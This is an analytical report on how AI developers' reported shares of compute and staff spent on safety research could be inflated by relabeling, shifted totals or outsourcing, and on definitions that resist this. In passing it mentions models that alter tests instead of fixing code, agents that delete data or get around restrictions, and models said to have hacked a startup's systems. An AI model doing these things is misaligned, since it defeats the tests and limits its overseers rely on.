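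On this reading, the 12 percent depends on deciding whether AI drove a piece of research and then whether that research was safety work. The same publication separately measures the share of research that Claude leads. For that measure, IT之家 reports, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records. Claude investigated how each task was done, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI was involved. A developer that sorted its computing jobs this way would have its own product assigning the labels.

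### Counting people and papers

After OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to provide safety staffing figures, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. The columnist reported in March 2026 that an estimated 373 people worked full time on safety at the four companies, or at most 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees.

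Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety work that included aligning models with human values, security, and preventing harm to users' mental health. It also looked for safety workers among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", people on temporary safety fellowships, and participants in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Counting bug bounty participants, who are usually outsiders, could make the safety share too high, while missing employees whose profiles don't mention their safety work would make it too low.

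Glass.ai attributed 119 of the 373 to Anthropic. The company objected that this figure "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks" and said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also considered the estimates too low, but none of the three offered another number. xAI did not reply.

Anthropic's objection may well be right. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may work on a product team under a job title that never mentions safety. But the same engineer probably also trains the model to be more helpful. Glass.ai counted people it could recognize from the outside, while Anthropic appealed to the work people do. Both approaches need a rule for how much of a mixed job has to concern risk before the person counts, and Anthropic's reply didn't include one.

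The staff count is also hard to reconcile with the compute figure. If safety research needs people more than chips, its share of staff should be larger than its share of compute, but it is 3.4 percent of staff and 6 percent of compute. At least part of the gap arises because the staff share is based on all 11,000 employees, including salespeople and lawyers, while the compute share is based only on Anthropic's research compute.

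In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The engineers took up different work, so this was more than a relabeling, but how much of the new work counts as safety work depends on the definition. Security keeps thieves from stealing and misusing a model, and also protects a trade secret. Reliability mostly means keeping the service available to paying customers. Privacy protects users, and the law often requires it anyway.

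Suppose that 80 of the engineers went to security, 50 to reliability and 20 to privacy (an invented split). Anthropic's safety staff would stay at Glass.ai's figure of 119 if only alignment, interpretability and evaluation count as safety. It would rise to 199 if security also counts, and to 269 if reliability and privacy do too. The compute share might hardly change under any of these definitions, because the added work needs few chips and much of it may fall outside research compute.

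Another outside measure uses publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a clear downward trend in the safety share of what Anthropic publishes. According to *safety blogs*, the data were 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety. The analysis then rounded each estimate to yes or no, so ten papers rated at 60 percent would count as ten safety papers, and ten rated at 40 percent would count as none.

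A title is also the easiest part of a paper for a company to change. The analysis includes an innocent explanation for the trend. Anthropic's product teams may have begun to publish more while safety research kept its share of the company's actual work.

### What investors learn

Safety spending would be easier to compare across companies in money, but Anthropic did not state what it spends on safety research in the draft prospectus for its share sale. The Indian Express, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear. Anthropic also told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. That competition could affect how teams label their work. If only one of the two budgets has room, a team with a dual-purpose project has a reason to describe it as the kind of work that budget funds, much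 as DXC's business units gained by proposing costs for the excluded category.

Anthropic filed publicly for the share offering on 26 October. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports computing and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. These expenses include the cost of serving customers, but the 6 percent safety share applies only to research, so taking 6 percent of the total, or $537 million, would be a mistake. If research accounted for half of the expenses, the safety share would come to about $270 million, assuming that one week in July was typical of the half-year. Business Today's *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'* could lead readers to make this mistake because it gives the figure as 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power, without mentioning research.

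A share offering may reverse the incentive to relabel capability work as safety work, because investors may prefer to hear that money went into a reliable product. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi criticizes Anthropic for downplaying its willingness to bear real costs for safety and for trying to sound like a normal business. A developer could therefore describe the same project as safety work to the public and as product quality to shareholders, and a reader could notice this by comparing the two descriptions.

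Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has a chapter for each of five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. The company plans to repeat the report every year. An annual report would be a natural place to publish the share of spending that goes to safety, so that readers could follow it over time.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Within a year, both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team, according to the columnist in Mint. People familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20 percent.

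OpenAI denied breaking the promise. In a letter later in 2024, it said it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured, over a multi-year period, and that this commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The 2023 announcement reads more naturally as a promise to the team, because "this effort" came directly after the description of the team's task. Under the broader reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little and still kept its promise by using the 20 percent for other safety work, such as testing models before release or checking customers' requests for misuse. OpenAI had not defined which kinds of work counted, and has published no figures that would let anyone check.

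The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it was based on the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, and its compute was growing fast. If OpenAI had 100 units a year at that point and doubled the amount each year, it would have 1,500 units in total over four years. Setting aside 20 units a year would fully keep the promise but give safety only 80 units, or 5.3 percent of the total.

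The dispute is over how much OpenAI delivered and what the promise covered. No known published allegation claims that OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer deliberately relabeled capability work as safety work.

### Proposals for a required share

So far these figures have affected little more than reputation, but that would change if governments required a minimum for safety work. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work as one possible use of its measurements. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government require developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability work. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough that the loss would be tolerable even if developers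 in effect spent all of it on capability work.

A minimum share is a notch, like the research thresholds in China's tax rules. A developer with 1,000 units of compute would need 250 units of safety work to comply, and 249 would not be enough. Many developers might be far below the minimum. If a developer of this size used half its compute for research and 6 percent of that half for safety, it would have 30 units of safety work. It would need 20 more to meet the starting level of 50 and 220 more to meet the full level of 250. Relabeling existing work would be far easier than giving up that much capability research or revenue.

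AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, because developers know far more about the work and most research is probably a mixture of both. It proposes that auditors check whether the work is public instead of whether it is safety work. Developers would have to publish the results of everything they ran on the compute allocated to safety, along with the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals how a model is built. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. Compute donated to outside safety nonprofits would also count toward the allocation.

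The group concedes that companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the research less useful. The method also works only on relabeled work that competitors would want. A developer could fill the allocation with tests of its own product that reveal little of use to rivals, or with pointless experiments that it would not mind publishing. Some real safety work also advances capability. The group projects that the 25 percent for safety would speed up capability as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on it directly, doubling the amount the rule was meant to allow.

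Other proposals limit capability work instead of requiring safety work. Dean and Larsen illustrate theirs with two invented disclosures. Capability research takes 66 percent of compute in the first and 20 percent in the second, where serving customers takes 51 percent. Such a limit rewards a developer for moving capability work into any other category, so an auditor would have to check product and monitoring compute as well as safety research. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count harmless work as capability than let capability work escape the limit. Anthropic likewise classified compute as capability when it served safety and capability equally.

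## How capability work could be counted as safety spending

Nobody has documented an AI developer using the methods below to inflate its safety share. This section describes what a developer could do, based on the accounting cases and on loopholes that writers on AI policy have pointed out. The example ledger is invented.

### One ledger, six safety shares

The developer uses 1,000 units of computing on research in a given period. For each row, the last column of the table gives the safety share of that computing if the developer counts the work in that row and every row above it as safety.

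| Work | Units | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 30 | 3% |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | 30 | 6% |
| Evaluations | 50 | 11% |
| Security | 20 | 13% |
| Training environments that reduce cheating and also raise task success | 20 | 15% |
| Post-training with human feedback | 150 | 30% |
| Pretraining (a model's first long training run) and capability experiments | 700 | not counted |

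The safety share rises from 3 to 30 percent only because the developer has widened the category, while the chips run the same jobs. The developer can defend each addition, since monitoring catches agents that delete data or get around restrictions, some evaluations look for dangerous abilities, and security protects the model from theft.

The training environments are practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A model trained to write code this way may learn to pass by altering the tests instead of fixing the program. Training in an environment that detects this teaches the model not to cheat, and the model then also completes more of the tasks properly.

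Post-training with human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers to teach the model both to refuse dangerous requests and to write the clear, useful answers that customers pay for. This row is as large as the five above it combined, so including it doubles the safety share.

Computing time also understates how much capability work the post-training row could bring into the safety category. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later o1, which was trained to reason at length. After a small amount of reasoning training, o1 did far better on difficult science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. Reasoning training differs from training on people's ratings, but both are post-training. A developer that counted all its post-training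 as safety could therefore include some of its most productive capability work.

A company could widen its safety spending category to include capability work, much as American health insurers counted office rent and company parties as quality improvement. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which proposes seven principles for AI accounting standards, lists deciding which activities to count among the main challenges.

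A wide category does less harm if the developer keeps its definition constant, because readers can follow the trend. If the developer reports 3 percent one year and 13 percent the next, after adding monitoring, evaluations and security to the category, readers who miss the change will think safety work has quadrupled. To prevent this, the developer would have to recalculate the earlier year under the new definition.

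### Shared costs and overhead

A developer can also count an entire cost as safety spending even though the same money paid for something else too. Accountants call this a joint cost. For example, a refinery makes gasoline and diesel from the same barrel of oil. Nothing about the barrel shows how much of its price belongs to each fuel, so the refinery has to choose a rule for splitting the price, and different sensible rules give different answers.

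In the ledger, the training environments are a joint cost of 20 units. Suppose teaching the model the same tasks without any checks for cheating would have taken 16 units, so the checks added 4. A separate project to reduce cheating would have taken 8. The developer could count only the 4 added units as safety. It could also split the 20 units in proportion to what the two projects would have cost separately, which gives safety a third, or 6.7 units. Or it could count all 20. With alignment and interpretability research included, safety's share of spending would be 3.4, 3.7 or 5 percent, respectively.

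The choice matters more for post-training because the row is so large. If one in ten of the rated answers concerns a dangerous request, splitting the row by number of answers would count 15 of its 150 units as safety spending, while claiming the whole row would count all 150.

Even a strict splitting rule affects only how the developer counts the work. In the model presented in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, fixing a safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capability. A developer could divide its joint costs carefully and still speed up capability through the work it recorded as safety.

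A developer has similar freedom in how it allocates overhead, which in a computing ledger includes failed jobs, tests of the machines and chips held in reserve. A building contractor may have one client who pays a fixed price and another who pays the job's costs plus a fee. The contractor has an obvious reason to charge more of its office rent to the second client.

Suppose 100 of the 700 units in the bottom row of the ledger are overhead of this kind. If the developer spreads them according to direct computing use, alignment and interpretability research receives 3.3 of them and the safety share rises to 3.3 percent. If it spreads them by headcount, and 15 percent of its researchers work on safety, the share is 4.5 percent. It could also say that it keeps the reserve chips ready for urgent safety work and assign all 100 units to safety, for a share of 13 percent.

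How a developer classifies unused chips can affect its reported safety spending more than the research itself does. In Dean and Larsen's first invented disclosure, idle compute takes 7 percent of the total, while research with minimal effects on capability takes 4 percent. They put idle compute, which covers spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in use, in a separate category. A developer that counted it all as safety research would raise the safety figure from 4 to 11 percent.

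### New names for old projects

Renaming a project can move its spending directly from the capability row of the ledger to the safety row. For example, a manager could accurately describe a project that trains a model to find mistakes in its own answers as "reasoning" in one year's plan and "honesty" in the next. The developer could also transfer a whole team to its safety department and count all of the department's work as safety. If the team accounts for 5 percent of the developer's spending, the safety share rises from 3 to 8 percent, though the team may be running the same experiments as before.

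DXC's data center move is the closest accounting counterpart. "Integration" was a plausible label for the cost of the move, and once the planning group had accepted it, DXC kept applying it for six quarters. A research project could likewise keep a safety label after its goals had changed.

Renaming 50 units of capability work as safety spending produces the same disclosure as moving 50 units into safety research, but it leaves the research unchanged. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes one baseline case in which taking compute from customers and spending it on safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. These figures are assumptions and outputs of a model, in which the probability falls because the extra safety research produces knowledge. Renamed capability work would produce little or none of that knowledge.

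### The choice of total

Some methods raise the share of spending counted as safety by reducing the total it is measured against, without moving any spending into the safety category. These are not classification shifting in the strict sense, which leaves the total unchanged.

Suppose that 500 of the 700 units in the bottom row go into one long training run for the developer's next product. The developer could argue that this run is production, much as a carmaker separates its factory from its design office. Its research total would then fall from 1,000 units to 500, and the share spent on alignment and interpretability research, which is 30 units, would rise from 3 percent to 6. If the developer also counted everything down to post-training as safety, its safety share would be 300 out of 500 units, or 60 percent, which is 20 times the strictest figure for the same spending.

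Chinese companies seeking the research tax cut apparently did not shrink their sales figures in this way, perhaps because their managers' reputations depended on those figures. Fewer people probably rely on an AI developer's total for research computing, so a low total would cause the developer's managers less trouble.

A developer may also have several legitimate totals against which to measure its safety share. Anthropic published the share for all research and a second figure twice as high, which Business Today and most other outlets read as the share for AI-driven research alone. A developer that published only the higher figure could describe it accurately and still give most readers the wrong impression.

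A developer could also report safety research as a share of the compute it owns rather than the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the two because some developers mainly rent from cloud companies. If the developer in the ledger rents 600 of its 1,000 units and does all its alignment and interpretability research on its own chips, that research makes up 3 percent of the compute it uses but 7.5 percent of the compute it owns. The second figure would be almost meaningless for such a developer, but a short press summary might not mention the difference.

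### The choice of week and unit

Companies sometimes repay loans just before the end of the financial year and borrow again just after, so that the balance sheet shows less debt than they usually carry. Accountants call this window dressing. A developer could do something similar by measuring the share of its spending that goes to safety in a week when capability research is unusually low.

Ghaffary mentions that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. A pause like this could raise a developer's safety share without any added safety work. If the developer in the ledger suspends a training run that uses 400 units, its active research total falls to 600 and the share of alignment and interpretability rises from 3 to 5 percent. If the total includes the idle chips, the share stays at 3 percent. OpenAI has not published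 a safety share for the period, so the pause did not raise any published figure. A reader of any one-week figure needs to know what else the developer was running that week.

A developer can also choose the unit in which it reports its safety work. Similarly, a multinational company can report its growth in dollars or at constant exchange rates, and may be tempted to stress whichever looks better that year. If 40 of the invented developer's 250 researchers work on alignment and interpretability, it can report that safety takes up 16 percent of its research staff instead of 3 percent of its research computing. The staff figure may describe the effort better, but the choice becomes suspect if the developer switches units whenever the other gives a higher figure.

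### Work done outside the company

In off-balance-sheet financing, a company makes its debts look smaller by putting some of them in a separate entity whose accounts it does not have to combine with its own. An AI developer could similarly lower its reported research total by paying another company to do part of its capability work.

AI Futures Project describes how training work might be counted as customer service under a rule that requires developers to spend most of their compute on customers. An outside company could use a developer's model to generate training data or practice attempts for reinforcement learning, then grade or filter the results and send them back. The developer would record the compute as service to a customer, although the main product would be training material for its next model.

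If the developer in the ledger moved 400 units of capability work to a supplier, its research total would fall to 600 units and its safety share would rise from 3 to 5 percent. If the supplier were another AI developer that publishes its own disclosure, it would count the 400 units as serving customers, so neither company would report them as capability research. A safety share measured in money would be harder to distort this way, because the developer would still have to pay the supplier, though it could record the payment as a purchase of data.

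Computing for ordinary customers can have the same effect without any supplier. When a developer trains a new model on its customers' conversations, the chips that answered those customers have also produced training data. Dean and Larsen mark this part of customer computing separately in their example, where it takes 2 percent of all compute. AI Futures Project goes further and proposes that developers agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside sources.

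Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains why outside work needs separate attention. Auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see follows the allocation the developer claims and that there is no compute they cannot see. Even a perfect check of every job in the developer's own records would miss the 400 units at the supplier. Lifland also mentions that a developer could use other companies' models for its own research, which might look like an ordinary software subscription.

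### Why errors are hard to see

In the ledger, a shift of 50 units looks very different depending on which figure a reader compares it with:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and capability experiments | 700 | 650 | −7% |
| Alignment and interpretability research | 30 | 80 | +167% |
| Total research computing | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |

The 7 percent drop in the large category could easily be ordinary variation. The increase in the small category is hard to miss, but readers who want more safety work will be pleased and may not ask where it came from. The 50 units are 5 percent of the total, the old rule-of-thumb limit for an immaterial error, but they make up more than 60 percent of the safety work the developer now reports.

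The developer could match the Chinese tax case with a much smaller shift. In that case, relabeled costs made up about 24 percent of the research spending that companies at the threshold reported. With 30 units of real safety work, the developer would reach that proportion by relabeling 9.6 units, or 1.4 percent, of its capability experiments as safety work. Its safety share would rise from 3 to about 4 percent. Nothing suggests that AI developers relabel at the Chinese rate.

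Even random mistakes tend to inflate a small category, because there is far more work outside it than inside. Let $s$ be the true safety share and $e$ the fraction of all work that gets the wrong label, the same for both kinds of work. The recorded share is then

$$s(1-e) + (1-s)e.$$

With a true share of 3 percent and an error rate of 2 percent, the recorded share is

$$0.03(0.98) + 0.97(0.02) \approx 4.9\%.$$

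In this example, 0.6 units of safety work are recorded as other work, and 19.4 units of other work are recorded as safety. About 40 percent of the recorded safety work is actually other work, even though 98 percent of all the work is labeled correctly and nobody favored either category. An auditor who reports only the overall accuracy would make the records look very good. The error rate within the safety category is more informative, and an auditor can find it only by sampling the jobs recorded as safety.

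The same arithmetic makes it hard to infer intent from an inflated share. A developer whose employees or software sort thousands of jobs a day will probably report too much safety work unless someone corrects for this. Errors that all come from the same few teams, or that increase just before a report is due, would be more suspicious.

### Relabeling without deception

Dean and Larsen call the ways to defeat a computing disclosure "attacks", and mark seven of them on a diagram of how companies would log, sort and publish their computing. Two especially concern them because they can happen without explicit deception. These are external compute, which covers capability work outside the company, and misclassifying capability compute as something else. They call both Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

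A company could start using external compute because it is short of chips. A research team that cannot get enough of them might buy training data from a supplier that can deliver quickly. The safety share then rises, though nobody on the team intended it, because the work no longer counts toward the company's total. If managers later notice that using outside suppliers helps the company meet its target, they have little reason to discourage it.

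Misclassification could start with an equally ordinary request. Suppose the invented developer promises to spend 10 percent of its research computing on safety, and a manager asks each team which of its projects might qualify. The teams review their borderline projects and find some safety value in most of them. The manager accepts each case on its merits, and the company reaches 10 percent without starting any new work. No one has lied, and each decision might survive a review. But nobody has asked the teams which of their existing safety projects mainly improve the product, so the errors all overstate safety spending.

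The innocent explanation should be taken seriously because much of this work is both safety and capability work. Someone who trains a model to admit when it has failed a task may see this as safety work, and may have joined the company to do it, even if customers value the result mainly because it saves them time. Researchers who worry about models deceiving people will also count work on honesty as safety, while those who worry about theft will count security.

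What counts as safety research has also changed quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts published safety papers by subject and finds that interpretability and other attempts to understand models fell from 55.9 percent of them in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025. Papers on robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling together rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act, nearly disappeared. The percentages are unstable for years with fewer than 50 papers, but the change is large. *Whose Safety?* links the change to the arrival of chat models, which brought more work on safeguards, alignment training and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave.

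Much of this newer research is closer to a commercial product than the older theory was. A developer that followed researchers' use of the word "safety" over those years would therefore have come to count more product-related work as safety, without deciding to widen the category. The developer might still have misled readers who assumed the older meaning.

Labeling capability work as safety work distorts the safety share by the same amount whether it is done by mistake or on purpose, so a reader who only wants to know how much safety work took place does not need to know the motive. The motive matters when assigning blame or choosing a remedy. A fine may deter a manager who relabels work on purpose, but it will do little to stop a researcher who believes the label is right.

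Dean and Larsen suggest that a disclosure should state explicitly that the company is not using outside compute for capability work or classifying such work as something else. Someone would then have to check both claims before signing, even at a company where nobody meant to mislead. Dean and Larsen expect the chief executive and board to order their own checks to make sure the statement is true. They accept that a dishonest executive could still deceive readers and that employees could hide work from the company's leaders.

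## Definitions that resist relabeling

A chief executive's signed statement that the company has not classified capability work as safety work means little until the company and its readers agree on the boundary between the two. Any definition will leave some room for judgment, but a good one makes work hard to reclassify, because the developer would have to change what its chips run rather than just reword a project plan.

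### Four ways to define safety work

Under a purpose test, work counts as safety if the developer does it to reduce risk. Under an effect test, it counts if it actually reduces risk, usually with a limit on how much it may also improve the model's abilities. An activity list names the kinds of work that count. Under an organizational test, anything the safety department does counts.

Applying these definitions to the 1,000-unit ledger requires a few more invented details. Of the 50 units spent on evaluations, 20 go to tests for dangerous abilities and 30 to measuring how well the models write code. Of the 30 units spent on alignment and interpretability research, 10 go to work that also makes training more efficient. The safety department runs all the alignment and interpretability research and the tests for dangerous abilities, and other departments run everything else.

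| Definition of safety work | What counts in the ledger | Units | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk is one of the purposes | Everything except coding tests, pretraining and capability experiments | 270 | 27% |
| Reducing risk is the main purpose | Alignment and interpretability, monitoring, danger tests, security | 100 | 10% |
| It reduces risk and has minimal effect on capability | The same, minus the 10 units that make training more efficient | 90 | 9% |
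| It is on a list: alignment, interpretability, evaluation | Alignment and interpretability, all evaluations | 80 | 8% |
| The safety department does it | Alignment and interpretability, danger tests | 50 | 5% |

If a purpose test counts any project that has risk reduction among its aims, a developer can meet it by rewording a project plan. Adding a sentence about honesty to the plan of a 50-unit reasoning project raises the developer's safety share from 27 to 32 percent, and nobody can prove that honesty was not among the aims. Requiring risk reduction to be the main purpose is harder to get around, because the budget request or the launch announcement may show a different one. A purpose test is also more practical than one based on effects, because people usually know why they started a project but may not learn its effects for years.

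Rewording a plan doesn't change how an effect test classifies the work. A developer could instead split a project in two, so that one team does the research as safety work and another later uses the result to speed up training. It could also measure the effect too early, or with a test that doesn't show the improvement. An outside auditor would struggle to object. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that people outside the leading AI companies have a poor understanding of how better data, better algorithms and more reinforcement learning each produce new abilities.

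An activity list is the easiest of these definitions to apply to a single job, but it encourages a developer to fit other work under the listed names. The 30 units of coding tests already count in the table because the list includes "evaluation". If the list included only "evaluation for dangerous abilities", the share would drop from 8 to 5 percent. A developer can also do more of any listed activity that is cheap. Another 100 units of repeated tests for dangerous abilities would raise the share to 16 percent (180 of 1,100 units), even if the tests found nothing new. Lists also become outdated, as the rapid change in the subjects of published safety papers suggests.

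An organizational test gives a figure quickly because departments have budgets, but transferring a 50-unit team into the safety department doubles that figure from 50 to 100. The test also misses monitoring and security when other departments run them. Anthropic objected to the outside count of its safety staff for a similar reason.

A definition can combine tests, so that work counts only if it is on the list, has risk reduction as its main purpose and has minimal effect on capability. Only 40 units of the ledger pass all three tests. A developer would find that figure hard to inflate, but it leaves out 50 units of monitoring and security that reduce risk, only because they are not on the list.

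### Counting doubtful work as capability

People who want to limit capability research have had to define it. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for such a definition. Cutting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially. That should remain true even if companies change or redescribe their activities to stay outside the definition. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how useful it is for capability. The last requirement resembles ICAEW's condition that criteria be reliable.

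Westover and Sheffield note that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would satisfy all three requirements. They still exempt "narrow safety activities", because a company needs some compute outside the limit to improve safety, and "narrow product development", because they think giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They would drop either or both exemptions if the line proved too hard to apply. Without the safety exemption, the definition could still limit capability work, but it couldn't be used to calculate a safety share because it would have no safety category.

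Overcounting capability work makes sense when that work is limited. Suppose a developer may spend at most 200 units on capability work. If 20 units of harmless work wrongly count toward the limit, the developer has 180 left for real capability work, and progress is slower than intended. If 20 units of capability work wrongly count as harmless, it can spend 220 units on capability work. The second error is more dangerous because the developer gains from it and can repeat it.

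Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computing as negligible. This is sensible for a limit on capability work. A job of 2 units is 0.2 percent of the ledger, and if a small experiment yields a better training method, the developer still needs a lot of computing to use it, which the limit covers. Ignoring small jobs is riskier for a safety share, because ten such jobs total 20 units, or 40 percent of a safety category of 50.

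Dean and Larsen count compute as capability if it has any positive effect on capability, even if the same work also improves safety. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports this work.

They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that many cases fall near the edge. In their view, the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use its internal non-capability compute to make large gains in capability, so a hard case matters only if it could allow such gains. Data filtering is hard to classify. A developer that removes instructions for making weapons from its training data reduces a risk but may not improve the model at all, so filtering falls outside the rule about positive effects, even though it is on the list of central examples.

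Their wording also varies in strictness. The general rule refers to "any" positive effect, but the category of non-capability research allows "minimal" effects, and safety-related internal inference need only avoid "significant" ones. In the ledger, 90 units reduce risk with minimal effect on capability. But interpretability helps engineers find faults in a model, monitoring lets a company run its agents with less supervision, and danger tests reveal what a model can do. A strict reader might find some positive effect on capability in each and count only the 20 units of security, which would reduce the share from 9 percent to 2.

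Both proposals make capability the default. Dean and Larsen define capability research as all research compute that does not qualify for the non-capability category, so an undescribed or doubtful job counts as capability until someone shows otherwise. This changes the effect of careless labeling. With errors of 2 percent in both directions, a true safety share of 3 percent appears as 4.9 percent. Suppose the default cuts the fraction of other work that wrongly enters the safety category to 0.1 percent, but excludes 20 percent of real safety work. The recorded share is then

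$$0.03(0.80) + 0.97(0.001) \approx 2.5\%.$$

The new figure is somewhat too low, where the old one was far too high.

Not all work outside capability is safety work. In Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure for a company without any limits, 34 percent of compute is not capability work. Serving customers takes 19 of those 34 points and idle chips take 7, which leaves at most 8 for safety. A broad definition of capability keeps training runs out of the safety figure, but a developer could still count product work as safety. That would matter more to someone who wants to know how much safety research took place than to someone who wants to slow AI progress.

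The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy research organization, prefers a narrower target. It wants policymakers to name the automated AI research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Developers that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from those activities into spreading the use of existing AI or making further automation safer. Fist and colleagues say any intervention should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.

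An honest developer would lose less under this approach, since most of its research would be outside the rule, but a dishonest developer could evade the rule more easily by describing a named activity as something else. The dishonest developer would have little need to inflate its safety figure, though, because it could comply by giving the compute to customers.

### Wording from insurance, tax and official statistics

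To keep out general overhead, American regulators require that spending health insurers count as quality improvement be "directly related" to it. Only later examinations could show whether insurers now count less overhead. A similar rule for AI safety spending would exclude the ledger's 100 units of failed jobs and reserve chips. It would do little about post-training, which relates directly to both safety and the product.

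The US research credit has a stricter, four-part test. The cost must be one that tax law treats as a research expense. The work must aim to discover information that is technological in nature, and the company must intend to use that information for a new or improved product or process. Finally, substantially all of the work, defined in the regulations as at least 80 percent, must belong to a process of experimentation. Congress narrowed the definition in 1986, five years after creating the credit, because it believed companies were claiming almost any cost of developing a product.

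In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner* (2023), a shipbuilder argued that it met the 80 percent rule because most of a vessel's design was new. The appeals court held that the fraction had to measure employees' work, not the number of new parts, and the company had not shown how much of that work was experimentation. An AI developer could likewise have to show what its teams did and how it used its chips. Stating that the finished model was safer than the last one would not be enough.

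Under a rule that counts a project as safety only if at least 80 percent of it is safety work, post-training would not qualify if only one in ten of the rated answers concerned a dangerous request. But a developer could still add 7.5 units of capability experiments to a project with 30 units of genuine alignment research and count all 37.5 as safety.

*Union Carbide v. Commissioner* (2012) dealt with a joint cost. The chemical company had tested new processes during ordinary production runs and claimed the raw materials as research supplies. The courts disallowed the materials that it would have bought anyway to make the goods it sold. By the same reasoning, the developer in the ledger could count only the 4 units that the checks for cheating added to the cost of its training environments, not the 16 units it would have spent anyway on teaching the tasks.

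The research credit also requires consistency over time. It rewards spending above a base that depends on earlier years, so a company could gain by widening its definition only in the current year. The law therefore requires companies to apply the current definition to the base years too, even when it is too late to amend those years' tax returns. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that widened its safety category would have to restate its earlier safety shares. The tax rule also reduces what a company gains from overcounting by the same amount every year, because the overcounting raises the base too. A similar rule would not have this effect on safety shares, because readers reward a high share as well as a growing one.

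Laplante and colleagues found signs that companies still use ambiguity about indirect costs to claim more research spending, long after Congress tightened the definition. Their results don't show how much more companies would have claimed under the older definition.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes the *Frascati Manual*, a guide to research statistics, so that countries measure research in the same way. In the 2015 edition, an activity counts as research and development if it meets five criteria. It must be novel (aimed at new findings), creative (based on original ideas, not routine changes), uncertain in its outcome, and systematic (planned and budgeted). Others must also be able to use or reproduce its results.

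These criteria would separate safety research from routine safety operations. Developing a new way to detect a deceptive model would qualify as research, but running the finished detector every day or repeating a standard danger test before each release would not. Without that distinction, a reader might mistake 30 units of monitoring for 30 units of research. But the criteria cannot separate safety from capability, because an experiment with a new pretraining method is also novel, creative, uncertain, systematic and reproducible.

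The manual's long use in official surveys is also weak evidence that its criteria would resist relabeling, because a company usually gains nothing from reporting a high figure in a statistical survey. It has more to gain when it claims a tax credit or publishes a safety share.

### Measuring the effect on capability

An effect test needs a way to measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to provide one in *Safetywashing* (2024), which tested whether models that score well on safety benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) are simply the more capable models.

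They collected the scores of dozens of language models on common capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Principal component analysis, a method for summarizing many related measurements, combined these into a single capability score for each model. That score captured roughly three quarters of the variation in the results. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order. For $n$ models, with $d_i$ the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

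$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 on one safety test, the correlation between the capability and safety ranks is 0.9. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 on a second safety test, it is 0.3. A developer could raise its score on the first test just by training a more capable model.

Like the first test, many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with model capability. The correlation was around 0.8 for ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Other benchmarks had weak or negative correlations. For example, more capable models did much worse on a test of hazardous knowledge, where knowing less counts as safer.

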